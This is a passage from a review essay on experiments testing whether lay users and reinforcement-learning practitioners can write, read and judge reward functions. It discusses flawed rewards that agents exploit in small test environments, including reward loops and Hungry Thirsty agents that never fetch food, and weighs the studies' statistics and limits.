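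Since people prefer goals, software could let them state a goal and then build the reward function from it. Rani and colleagues propose a way to do this. When the agent ends the task, it receives a positive score for each fact in the goal, and everything else scores zero. They argue that the agent is then rewarded only for ending in a state that satisfies the goal.

That is true for a goal with one fact, but it fails for longer goals under the paper's own rule for adding up scores. Suppose the goal is for the suitcase to be at its destination and the robot's gripper to be empty, with one point for each fact. The gripper is empty at the start, so the robot can end the task immediately and earn 1 point. If it delivers the suitcase first and ends the task seven steps later, it earns 2 points, which with γ = 0.9 are worth 2 × 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.96. The best policy is therefore to quit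 at once. The error is in a side result and does not affect the experiment, but it illustrates how a simple reward can mislead even specialists.

### What people read

The second group of fifteen saw a correct goal or a correct reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly for 42 of 45 goals (93.3%) and 41 of 45 rewards (91.1%), where guessing would give 33%. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know, the reward score means they knew the answer about 87% of the time.

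Participants took about 91 seconds to read a reward and about 83 to read a goal. Neither this difference nor the difference in mental demand was statistically significant. Participants reported slightly more effort with rewards (6.8 against 5.8 out of 20), and twelve of the fifteen called rewards the more challenging format.

Participants did much better at reading rewards than at writing them, but the reading task was easier in ways that matter for judging a reward. A reader could look for the largest score in the table, such as one for ending the task with the suitcase delivered, and pick the video that ends that way, without considering every other behaviour the robot was capable of.

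A reader could also ignore the arithmetic, guess what the designer wanted and choose the video that shows it. On a correct reward, this works whenever the guess is right, because the intended behaviour earns the most. On a flawed reward, it leads the reader to approve the flaw. With the cleaning robot's reward, for example, they would predict a clean floor and miss the dropping trick. A score of 91% on correct rewards therefore doesn't show whether readers worked out what the agent would do or guessed what the designer wanted.

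A test with flawed rewards could distinguish them, and the writing task had already produced 24. Readers could see one of these reward tables next to two videos, one of the behavior its writer intended and one of the behavior value iteration predicts. A harder version would leave out the videos, since they could give the exploit away, and ask readers to describe what the agent will do.

### Equal performance and reliable performance

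Rani and colleagues conclude that lay users are "equally capable" of specifying and interpreting rewards and goals. This is a reasonable summary of how the two formats compared in a small study, but the evidence for equality is imprecise. In the reading task, people did 2 percentage points worse with rewards than with goals. If all the answers are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from about 13 points worse to 9 points better.

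Lay users do as well with rewards as with goals, but they still aren't reliable. In the main study, they did better with rewards than with goals but got most of the rewards wrong. In the two follow-ups, a third of the rewards were wrong, although the tasks were small enough to fit into one table. An owner relying on rewards written this way would need to check them further before using them.

The experiment also had no expert group, so it doesn't show how lay users compare with trained people. Rani and colleagues point out that even experts make mistakes, and cite earlier work by Booth and colleagues on practitioners.

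Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give several reasons. Participants could easily list every fact, which they could not do in a realistic environment. Simple tasks may also hide difficulties that harder ones would reveal, and tiredness or distractions at home may have affected the answers. The environments involved no chance, and agents could not get stuck in loops.

The absence of loops matters most for judging rewards. Suppose a writer gives 10 points for picking the suitcase up from its starting place and 50 points for ending the task after delivery. If the robot picks it up, moves, puts it down and then ends the task, it earns about 58.5 points with γ = 0.99. But if the robot can return the suitcase to its starting place, it can keep picking it up and putting it back forever, and earn about 503. Allowing the loop therefore turns an overspecified but correct reward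 into a badly wrong one. Sixteen of the 21 correct rewards in the main study contained more scores than necessary, and the results do not show how many would still be correct in an environment with loops.

### Lay people as teachers

Earlier experiments did allow loops, and lay people's rewards often encouraged them. In these experiments, people watched an agent and rewarded or punished what it did, rather than writing a rule in advance. Software can fit a reward function to such responses and train the agent on it, so the person supplies a reward function without ever seeing it as a whole.

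Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that all previous systems that learned from human teachers valued future rewards less than is usual in reinforcement learning. Programmers who write a reward by hand rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but some of these systems used 0.7 or 0.75, and one used 0. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward for each action, so the reward labels the action as right or wrong.

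Knox and Stone traced the need for this short-sightedness to human teachers' habit of giving more reward than punishment overall. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people did this, and the remaining person gave equal amounts. Some of these people were training Tetris agents that averaged less than one completed line per game. When teachers give so much reward, some path that leads back to its own starting point is likely to earn a positive total, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. Like the bonus for steps towards a goal, a positive circuit can keep a far-sighted agent away from the goal, because the rewards stop there.

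To test the explanation, they took reward functions that software had fitted to the responses of 19 people in a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained new agents on each reward function, changing only γ, which sets how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 1, all 19 reward functions produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did.

Knox and Stone point out that the 19 people in this test had taught an agent with γ = 0 and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people each taught a robot to find water in a 30-square maze, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Success again fell as γ rose. People adapted to some extent, since most of those with far-sighted agents gave more punishment than reward, but 86.6% of the teachers still created positive circuits.

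The designer can also change the learning problem to suit the teacher. Agents with γ = 0.99 learned well when Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start after it reached the water, without ending its stream of rewards. Setting γ to 0 also works, but then the teacher has to guide every step, and the agent cannot find a better route than the one it was taught. So whether a teacher's rewards match the intent depends partly on a setting the teacher may not know about.

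### Reward as a message

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why people reward in this way. It distinguishes using a reward as an incentive that the learner will try to collect from using it as a message that an action was right. In many situations, a teacher would give the same rewards for either purpose. The rewards differ when an agent can go in circles, because a teacher who praises every correct step sends a clear message but also lets the agent earn unlimited praise.

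In the first experiment, online participants taught virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden, on a three-by-three grid. Each person saw all 24 moves a dog could make, one at a time, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to treats. Participants also said which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would accept, such as two scoldings to get three praises. By these judgments, 36 of 39 people had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The researchers did not have to assume how bad a scolding is relative to how good a treat is.

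The teachers fell into two main groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn treats by walking back and forth. Only five of those sixteen had not mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most had understood where the dog was supposed to go.

Feedback on isolated moves might exaggerate the problem, because a teacher who follows one dog over time could phase the rewards out. Two further experiments partly support this. People taught a dog programmed to improve regardless of what they did, and they gave smaller rewards as it got better. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the total reward for the six-step loop that Ho and colleagues tested no longer differed reliably from zero. However, the rewards for individual correct steps were still positive,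 so other loops could still have had a positive total.

The most informative experiments, run in three versions with 180 people each, used learners that responded to the feedback. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated the feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently went on to complete the task. The reward maximisers tended to exploit the rewards along the path. Their teachers could see this and had been told that a bonus depended on the result, but Ho and colleagues found no evidence that the teachers reduced the rewards in response. Teachers generally did worst with the learners that were best at maximising reward.

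These teachers were giving rewards rather than reviewing a finished reward function, and nobody had told them that the learner would maximise its total reward. The participants in *Goals vs. Rewards* had seen scores accumulate in a video, which may have led them to think about the total. So the teaching experiments show what people assume by default, which some instruction might change. The same default could also affect how people read a reward function. Someone who takes a score as a message about what is right would read a table of scores as a description of the desired behaviour and expect the agent to follow it. This would explain why people did so well with correct rewards. It also predicts that they would do badly with flawed ones, which neither set of experiments tested.

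### Giving people more help

Some studies make the task easier by letting people see the consequences of a reward as they adjust it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants set four weights that governed how a robot arm moved in relation to a person's head and torso, a vase and a table, and could simulate the arm's path after changing them. They worked faster, and their rewards led to better behaviour, when they designed a reward for one environment at a time than when they looked for a single reward to suit several. With a simulation, participants can see whether the arm passes close to the vase instead of having to predict it from the weights, but only in the simulated environments.

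More recent experiments collect the person's intent without asking them to write or read a rule. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for each of two tasks, people watched three examples of the desired behaviour and then answered ten questions about which behaviour they preferred. Software revised its estimate of the reward after every answer and used it to choose the next question. The study tests whether better-chosen questions and explanations of their purpose help the software recover the intended reward. Because it measures the person and the software together, a good result would not mean that the person could have judged the reward alone.

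Participants in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) corrected a robot's reward by guiding its arm as it carried a mug of coffee. The experimenters told them that the robot was "bad at this task" and listed four things it should do, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from electronics. The participants then had to demonstrate specifically what the robot had not understood. This is closer to finding a flaw than choosing a video for a correct reward is. But unlike an owner who has to approve a new reward, the participants knew from the start that there was a flaw and had a short list of things to check.

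## Experiments with reinforcement learning practitioners

Lay teachers tended to reward each correct step without considering how the rewards would add up. Practitioners learn early that an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so they ought to avoid this mistake. Two controlled studies tested practitioners in the small grid world Hungry Thirsty, one on writing reward functions and the other on choosing between two reward functions.

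### How practitioners usually check a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed. The respondents worked at two large companies and two US universities, and half had most recently designed a reward for a robot. 92% had used trial and error, meaning they wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and edited the reward.

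Eighteen of the 24 respondents had watched the agent after training, and 15 had plotted some measure of its performance. Only two had used the reward to score example trajectories, which requires no trained agent. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole they had seen an agent exploit. Thirteen had changed it because the agent had stopped improving, so practitioners edit rewards to help the agent learn as well as to correct which behavior is rewarded. Respondents could report only the loopholes they had noticed, so the survey does not measure how many they missed.

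*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts, but it cites Booth and colleagues and another paper from 2023 for this, so it isn't new evidence about current practice.

### The rules of Hungry Thirsty

Hungry Thirsty is a square grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only if the agent is at the food and isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

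The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back to the water.

The reward consists of four numbers, which apply, in order, when the agent is hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent's location does not affect the reward. The task metric gives one point for every step without hunger, so it can itself serve as the reward, written [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might still reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat.

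### Thirty practitioners with an hour each

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in an hour. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. The participants therefore had training, but not necessarily years of experience in designing rewards.

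Participants chose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud as they worked. They had to train at least three agents. They could watch the agents, see where on the grid the agents spent their time, and follow the task metric and their own reward on a graph. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Everyone received $40, and the ten people whose submissions trained the best agents received another $10.

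The researchers then checked whether each submitted reward was valid, meaning that its best policy does as well on the task metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. They computed both policies with value iteration and compared them over 100 test episodes. A reward could pass this test even if agents learned slowly from it. They repeated the check for different positions of the food and water.

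| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water closest together | Valid with food and water farthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six by six | 12 | 10 (5 steps apart) | 4 (16 steps apart) |
| Four by four | 18 | 15 (3 steps apart) | 10 (9 steps apart) |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The researchers switched to the smaller grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle. In the hardest layouts, a third of the rewards were valid on the large grid and just over half on the small one. The difference is consistent with distance causing the failures, but with groups of 12 and 18 it could also be chance. The overall figure was 47%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

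Watching the agents only partly protected participants against these failures. The food and water moved to new corners each time someone trained an agent, and four of the twelve possible placements put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents therefore had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Someone who saw an agent sitting at the water in that layout still had to work out whether the reward was wrong or the agent had not finished learning.

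A participant who was running out of time may also have submitted a reward they distrusted, because it was the best they had and the bonus depended on the trained agent's performance. The study therefore measures how often practitioners end up with a valid reward, and only indirectly how often they can tell whether a reward is valid.

Lay writers in the main study of *Goals vs. Rewards* also got 47% of their rewards right, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the tasks differed and the lay writers could not train an agent to test their rewards.

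### One reward in two layouts

Participant P23, who worked on the smaller grid, submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found that it is valid when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are as far apart as possible, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry but not thirsty, which an agent can do by staying at the water and drinking.

A rough estimate shows why the distance matters. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 per step. An agent that goes for food earns 0.5 per step on the way there, as long as it doesn't become thirsty. It then earns 1 per step while eating, for about ten steps on average before thirst sets in, and loses 0.05 per step on the way back.

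| Under P23's reward | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Eating for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Walking back thirsty | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Total | 11.35 in 16 steps | 14.05 in 28 steps |
| Average per step | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Average per step if thirst can strike on the way out | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Staying at the water, per step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the food is three steps away, the trip is clearly better than staying at the water. When it is nine steps away, the trip is almost exactly as good as staying if the estimate ignores that the agent can become thirsty on the way. The chance of arriving without thirst is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, for the near food and 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%, for the far food. The last average for the trip assumes that a thirsty agent turns back at once and takes one step to drink. These figures leave out discounting.

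P23 would have had to reduce the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to roughly 0.3 to make the long trip worthwhile. To find this limit, a reader has to combine the four numbers with the distance, the chance of thirst and what the agent loses by walking back. That is hard to do by eye, although a practitioner could do it on paper in a few minutes.

During the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect points at the water than look for food. P23 added that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty would make this worse. P23 still submitted a reward function that contains both of these rewards. Knowing about this type of flaw evidently did not stop P23 from including it, perhaps because the reward function worked in the layouts that P23 saw.

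### Scoring one state at a time

Most participants did not reason aloud about accumulated reward. Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in the transcripts and grouped the summaries into themes. 83% of participants set rewards by weighing how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. These figures add up to more than 100% because some participants did both.

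One participant, P25, gave the best state 1 and the worst state −1, then placed the other two between them. With the resulting rewards, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the best policy is to drink forever. P25 had decided that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, although the task metric counts only hunger. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty also reduces the reward earned on the walk back from the food. By the simpler of the two estimates above, a trip to food nine steps away earns (2.7 + 10 − 9)/28, or about 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying at the water.

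P23's reward already puts the four states in a reasonable order, so ranking them more carefully would not have been enough. Changing both middle numbers from 0.5 to 0.1 would fix the reward without changing the order, because a trip to the far food would then earn about 0.22 per step, while staying at the water would earn 0.1. The best policy depends not only on the order of the states but also on the gaps between the numbers and on how long the agent can remain in each state.

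Booth and colleagues consider this short-sighted scoring the main cause of the invalid rewards, and note that Knox and Stone found a similar habit in lay teachers. The explanation fits individual cases such as P25's well. But the percentages come from what people said while they worked, and someone can think about accumulation without mentioning it. P23's failure also shows that mentioning it doesn't guarantee a valid reward. For a stronger test, researchers could teach some practitioners to estimate the return of a few simple strategies before submitting, and check whether they wrote valid rewards more often than an untaught group.

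Participants also made the task harder than necessary. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], which is valid by definition, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards, perhaps out of habit, since larger tasks often require shaping. Participants tried about four rewards each. Half named an error they had noticed before making a change, while others chose at least some of their numbers with little reason. For example, P28 said when choosing the last of a reward's four numbers, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

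### Rewards fitted to an algorithm

Even a valid reward can mislead a practitioner who judges it by the agent it produces. If someone edits a reward until one algorithm learns well from it, another algorithm may learn badly from the same reward. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. They define a reward as overfitted if it leads to better scores on the task metric than some alternative in the setting where the practitioner tested it, but worse scores than that alternative across a wider range of settings. A setting consists of the algorithm, its adjustable parameters and the environment.

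The researchers first looked for overfitting without human participants. They trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward, ten times each, using a standard algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric over the course of training. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, produced an almost unrelated ranking (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

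Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07 between the rankings. This result is harder to interpret, because a different discount factor can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. Some of the disagreement between rankings may also be noise, since each score averages only ten training runs. To check this, the researchers trained 1,000 more agents on each of the most extreme rewards, and the differences remained.

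Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The researchers took 107 of the participants' rewards, all valid in easy layouts, and trained agents on them with four algorithms. Correlations between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with DDQN were free of hunger for about 232,000 of a million training steps, while those trained with A2C were free of hunger for 107. The researchers had picked this reward for its large gap, and extreme results tend to shrink when repeated. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps, which is still a ninefold gap.

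Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the user study's measure, which is looser than the formal definition. By this measure, a reward is overfitted if another reward that the same participant tried led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is an average of four more steps per 200-step episode.

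That is a small margin, and a submitted reward counted as overfitted if any alternative the participant had tried beat it under any of three algorithms. For someone who had tried four rewards, a random choice among them would fail to be the best under at least one algorithm at least 75% of the time. The 68% figure therefore shows that practitioners often passed over a reward that works better with another algorithm, but not that they had tailored the reward they submitted to their own algorithm, particularly as the test left out the algorithms they had chosen. When the comparison used average performance across all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

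One practitioner, P20, tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. DDQN agents avoided hunger for about 138,000 steps with the first and about 1,000 with the second. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], close to the one P20 abandoned. The larger scale doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, but it probably caused much of the difference by disrupting learning.

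Because of overfitting, good behaviour with one algorithm is weak evidence that other algorithms will learn from the same reward. In a small world, a practitioner can compute the best policy directly, as Booth and colleagues did, to see what behaviour a reward favours without relying on any learning algorithm. This is usually impossible in larger tasks, where training the agent with several algorithms is a substitute that takes more computation. Booth and colleagues also recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one that can be adjusted to help the agent learn. People judge the agent by the first version, so edits to the second don't change the standard.

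### Choosing between two rewards

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between two finished reward functions, rather than design their own, for the four-by-four version of Hungry Thirsty. All had done research in reinforcement learning, and three had applied it in their jobs.

Participants read the rules, took a short quiz and played the game themselves. The researchers told them they were working with a domain expert who had ranked 12 trajectories, and showed them the ranking with video clips. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one they thought better reflected the expert's preferences. They did four rounds in each of three conditions. In one they saw only the reward functions, in another they also saw each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and in the third they saw the coefficient and a plot of where the function's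 ranking differed from the expert's. They could return to the expert's ranking and the clips in every condition.

| Result | Rewards alone | With alignment score | With alignment score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time for four choices | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Six of the eleven participants took longer with the rewards alone, without the score, and still made worse choices. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Another said the trajectories contained all the necessary information but would be difficult and slow to work through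 on paper.

Guessing would give 50%, so practitioners who saw only the rewards did at most slightly better than chance. If the choices were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. Muslimani and colleagues also report that 55% of participants did no better than chance in this condition, meaning they got two or fewer of the four choices right. But 69% of people tossing a coin would do the same. At least three participants got all four right without the score. Among eleven people tossing coins, this would happen only about 3% of the time, so a few of the practitioners could probably judge these rewards well.

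The low average is more surprising given the reward pairs used. Muslimani and colleagues deliberately looked for rewards that scored states in the short-sighted way that Booth and colleagues had described. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward gave the agent points for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one did not. Anyone who always rejected such rewards would have chosen correctly at least 11 times in 12, about as often as participants with the score did. Most practitioners therefore failed to recognise one recurring flaw, even though they had played the game and the flaw was visible in a single number. The study provides little evidence about other flaws, because the 12 pairs contained hardly any.

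One pair of reward functions, [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], differed only in the second value. Agents trained on the first avoided hunger for an average of about 32 of 200 steps, compared with about one step for agents trained on the second.

### What a correct choice meant

In this study, the correct choice was the reward that produced better-performing agents. The researchers trained agents on every reward with three algorithms and many settings, then compared the agents' scores on the task metric. Using several algorithms reduces the risk of overfitting, but the comparison shows only which of two rewards works better in training, and both may be wrong.

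The pair that differs in a single number is probably a case of this. Under the better reward, [−5, 0, 3.25, 5], an agent that stays at the water loses nothing. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it gets there, and then loses 5 points for every step back. With this included, as in the fuller estimate for P23's reward, the agent loses about 15 points on average by going to the food. Staying at the water is therefore the best policy in that layout under both rewards. A participant who rejected both rewards would have been right about the intent, but the study didn't offer that option.

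Muslimani and colleagues also generated the expert's ranking from the task metric instead of asking a person, and the same metric determined which reward was the correct choice. The alignment score was therefore based on a ranking that was perfectly consistent and reflected exactly what the researchers would later measure. Real experts change their minds, overlook events and care about things that the metric omits, and any of these would make the score a poorer guide.

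Participants who saw the score could also choose correctly without understanding either reward, by picking the one with the higher score. All of them said that one of the conditions with a score made the decision easier, and 91% said that such a condition improved their understanding of the rewards. Their choices can't confirm this, because a person who understood the rewards and a person who simply followed the score would choose the same way. A trial in which the worse reward had the higher score would distinguish them. The plot may be more useful for understanding, since it shows which trajectories the reward misplaces, and 73% of participants liked the condition with the plot best. However, it raised the success rate by only two percentage points, a difference of one choice out of about 44 in each condition.

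The recorded times exclude both the work of producing the ranking and the time participants first spent studying it. The score saved about five and a half minutes over four choices, and an expert could easily spend longer than that watching 12 clips and ranking them. The expert has to do this only once, though, so the score would save time for a practitioner who compares many rewards against the same ranking.

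### One small world and two small samples

The two studies are only partly independent. Muslimani and colleagues chose Hungry Thirsty partly because practitioners were known to struggle with it, and they took their candidate rewards from those written by participants in Booth and colleagues' study, adding rescaled copies. Their study therefore tests whether practitioners notice a mistake that other practitioners had made, and it cannot show how common such mistakes are elsewhere.

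Hungry Thirsty may also be unusually likely to produce this mistake. The agent must complete a subgoal, can stay there indefinitely, and has a long and risky walk to the real goal. If a designer rewards the subgoal, the agent can keep collecting that reward instead of making the walk. In a task where the agent cannot repeat or prolong the subgoal, the same habit of scoring states might do no harm.

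In other respects, the task was easier than most real ones. The reward had only four numbers, the participants knew the task metric exactly, and agents took minutes to train. Booth and colleagues note that in many applications, defining the metric is itself difficult. More than half of the 30 trained participants still submitted an invalid reward, which is good evidence that training alone doesn't make people reliable. The result isn't an estimate of the failure rate in professional work, where rewards are more complicated but practitioners have weeks to design them and colleagues to help.

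In their 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues used a second domain, Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. They asked 11 other practitioners to set eight weights in the reward. Each practitioner studied 15 pairs of clips in which one of the researchers had marked the better landing. After every change, they could see which clip in each pair their reward favoured, but they could not train an agent. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards and counted how often the craft touched down on the pad.

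The six practitioners who also saw an alignment score averaged a success rate of 63%, and the five who did not averaged 20%. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one reward landed the craft almost every time and the other four almost never did. Those four practitioners had finished adjusting their weights without being able to see that their rewards would fail. The simulator's standard reward combines the same eight features and landed the craft on the pad in every test, so successful weights existed.

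## Experiments in which people judge the behaviour a reward produces

The practitioners whose Lunar Lander rewards failed could not watch a craft fly under those rewards. They would probably have seen the problem in a few seconds of video. Lay users can also watch a trained agent, since doing so requires no formula. Most people can recognise a backflip, as Ma and colleagues note, but few could define one in numbers.

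### From a reward to a clip

Researchers train an agent on each candidate reward, record its behaviour and show the clips to a person, who rates each clip or picks the better of two. Researchers can use these judgements to choose among finished rewards. Software can also learn a new reward from the judgements, in which case the person never approves or rejects a reward.

When people pick among finished rewards, a bad clip can come from a bad reward or from poor learning. Suppose half of the candidate rewards are sound. A sound reward produces good behaviour 60% of the time, and a flawed one does so 30% of the time, when the agent has not yet found the exploit. If a person recognises good behaviour perfectly and approves a reward whenever its clip is good, a third of the rewards they approve will still be flawed, and 36% of those they reject will be sound. Training three agents per reward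 and approving it if at least two behave well reduces these figures only to 25% and 31%.

### Ratings and comparisons from lay users

Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between two clips. A choice doesn't show how much better one clip is, and someone who thinks both are bad can't say so. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people rate one clip at a time instead. The software predicts a return for every clip and sets the boundaries between ratings so that each rating covers the same number of clips as it did in the person's ratings. It then adjusts the reward until the predictions fit those ratings.

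Twenty people who were unfamiliar with the simulations each spent 30 minutes giving clips one of two ratings and another 30 minutes choosing between two clips at a time. The clips lasted one to two seconds. Seven people taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The agent learned from the resulting reward during the session and kept learning after the person left.

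People gave about 14 ratings a minute but made 8.7 choices. White and colleagues conclude that rating is easier and more efficient. However, each choice involves two clips, so people saw more clips per minute when comparing them (about 17). A rating on a two-point scale also carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice, and less if most clips get the same rating. If nine clips in ten are bad, each rating carries about 0.47 bits on average, so 14 ratings carry at most 6.6 bits, compared with up to 8.7 for the choices. Ratings lose their advantage once fewer than about 15% of clips get the rarer rating. White and colleagues list unbalanced ratings as a limitation and expect the problem to grow during long training.

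Agents taught with ratings ran and swam at least about as well as those taught with choices, as measured by the simulator's own reward. But one of the seven rating sessions with the cheetah ended with a score below −10, whereas every other session ended with a positive score, usually above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the task, and they also report the average for the best three users of each simulation. That average helps to compare algorithms, but it leaves out the failures that matter most for deciding whether to rely on a lay user's judgement. One failure in seven sessions is compatible with a true failure rate between 3% and 51%.

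With both methods, an expert's feedback produced better agents than lay users' feedback did. The expert was one of the researchers and knew the simulations, the software and the hypothesis, so the gap may reflect practice with the set-up more than expertise in reinforcement learning. It may also be partly luck, because the expert did only one session per method and simulation.

The lay users found rating less demanding than choosing and felt more successful at it, though they liked both methods equally. One participant preferred choosing because it was more challenging.

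Two-second clips are long enough to show whether an agent is running, swimming or doing a backflip well, but they are much less suitable for the cleaning robot. A clip of the robot picking up dirt looks good even if the robot dropped that dirt a moment earlier. A person who judges each clip correctly on its own would therefore teach the software to reward collecting dirt, which is the flaw in the original reward.

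### What people's ratings have in common

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, developed a method that uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, it draws one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by predicted return. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their ratings. For example, if clips rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Kharyal and colleagues prove that with error-free ratings, the rewards that minimise the penalty are exactly those that rank every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. Clips with the same rating can be ranked in any order.

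Eight people tested the method, and each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulations, a reaching arm and a hopper. Each person chose how many rating classes to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. Agents trained with the new method learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with the older rating method on the same ratings. They also did almost as well as agents trained on ratings calculated from the simulator's reward. The people's ratings therefore contained most of the information the software needed, even though people used the scale very differently.

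The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that people have preferences that the simulator's reward doesn't capture. The participants could also have rated the clips inconsistently. Showing each person some clips twice would help separate the two explanations, because someone with a real preference should give a clip the same rating both times.

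Some participants put only one clip in a rating class. The software draws one clip from each class at every step, so it uses that clip every time, whereas it uses a given clip from a class of 30 in about one step in 30. One careless rating can therefore have a large effect on the learned reward, and the person who gave it has no way of knowing.

Participants reported a low workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7) and very little insecurity (1.29), but rated their own success at only 4.86. These ratings show that people don't mind the task, but they don't measure how well people do it. According to a review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the algorithms for learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

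### Scoring a policy against one's own reward

The participants in these studies judged fragments of behaviour and never said whether the final agent did what they wanted. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) asked people whether it did. Trinh and colleagues started from the premise that people often find it difficult to tell whether a robot's policy or learned reward matches their intent, so they wanted the robot to determine when it had seen enough demonstrations.

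The robot keeps a large set of reward functions that could explain the demonstrations so far. For each one, it calculates how far its current policy falls short of the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best policy and random behaviour:

shortfall = (V<sub>best</sub> − V<sub>robot</sub>) / (V<sub>best</sub> − V<sub>random</sub>),

where V is the expected return. In the user study, the robot stopped asking for demonstrations once it was confident that its shortfall was at most 0.3 under 95% of the plausible rewards. Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. Under one, the robot stopped when its policy had not changed for three demonstrations. Under the other, it set aside every fifth demonstration and stopped when its policy predicted all of those.

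Eleven people recruited on a university campus taught a simulated car and a robot in a grid world. In each case, they either received a reward function or designed their own, then gave demonstrations until the robot's stopping rule was met. They scored the final policy from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted their demonstrations and their intended reward, without knowing which stopping rule the robot had used.

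| Stopping rule | Grid world: average score | Grid world: states demonstrated | Driving: average score | Driving: states demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the shortfall | 4.31 | 22% | 4.15 | 25% |
| Unchanged policy | 3.47 | 45% | 3.00 | 69% |
| Held-out demonstrations | 4.00 | 64% | 4.00 | 60% |

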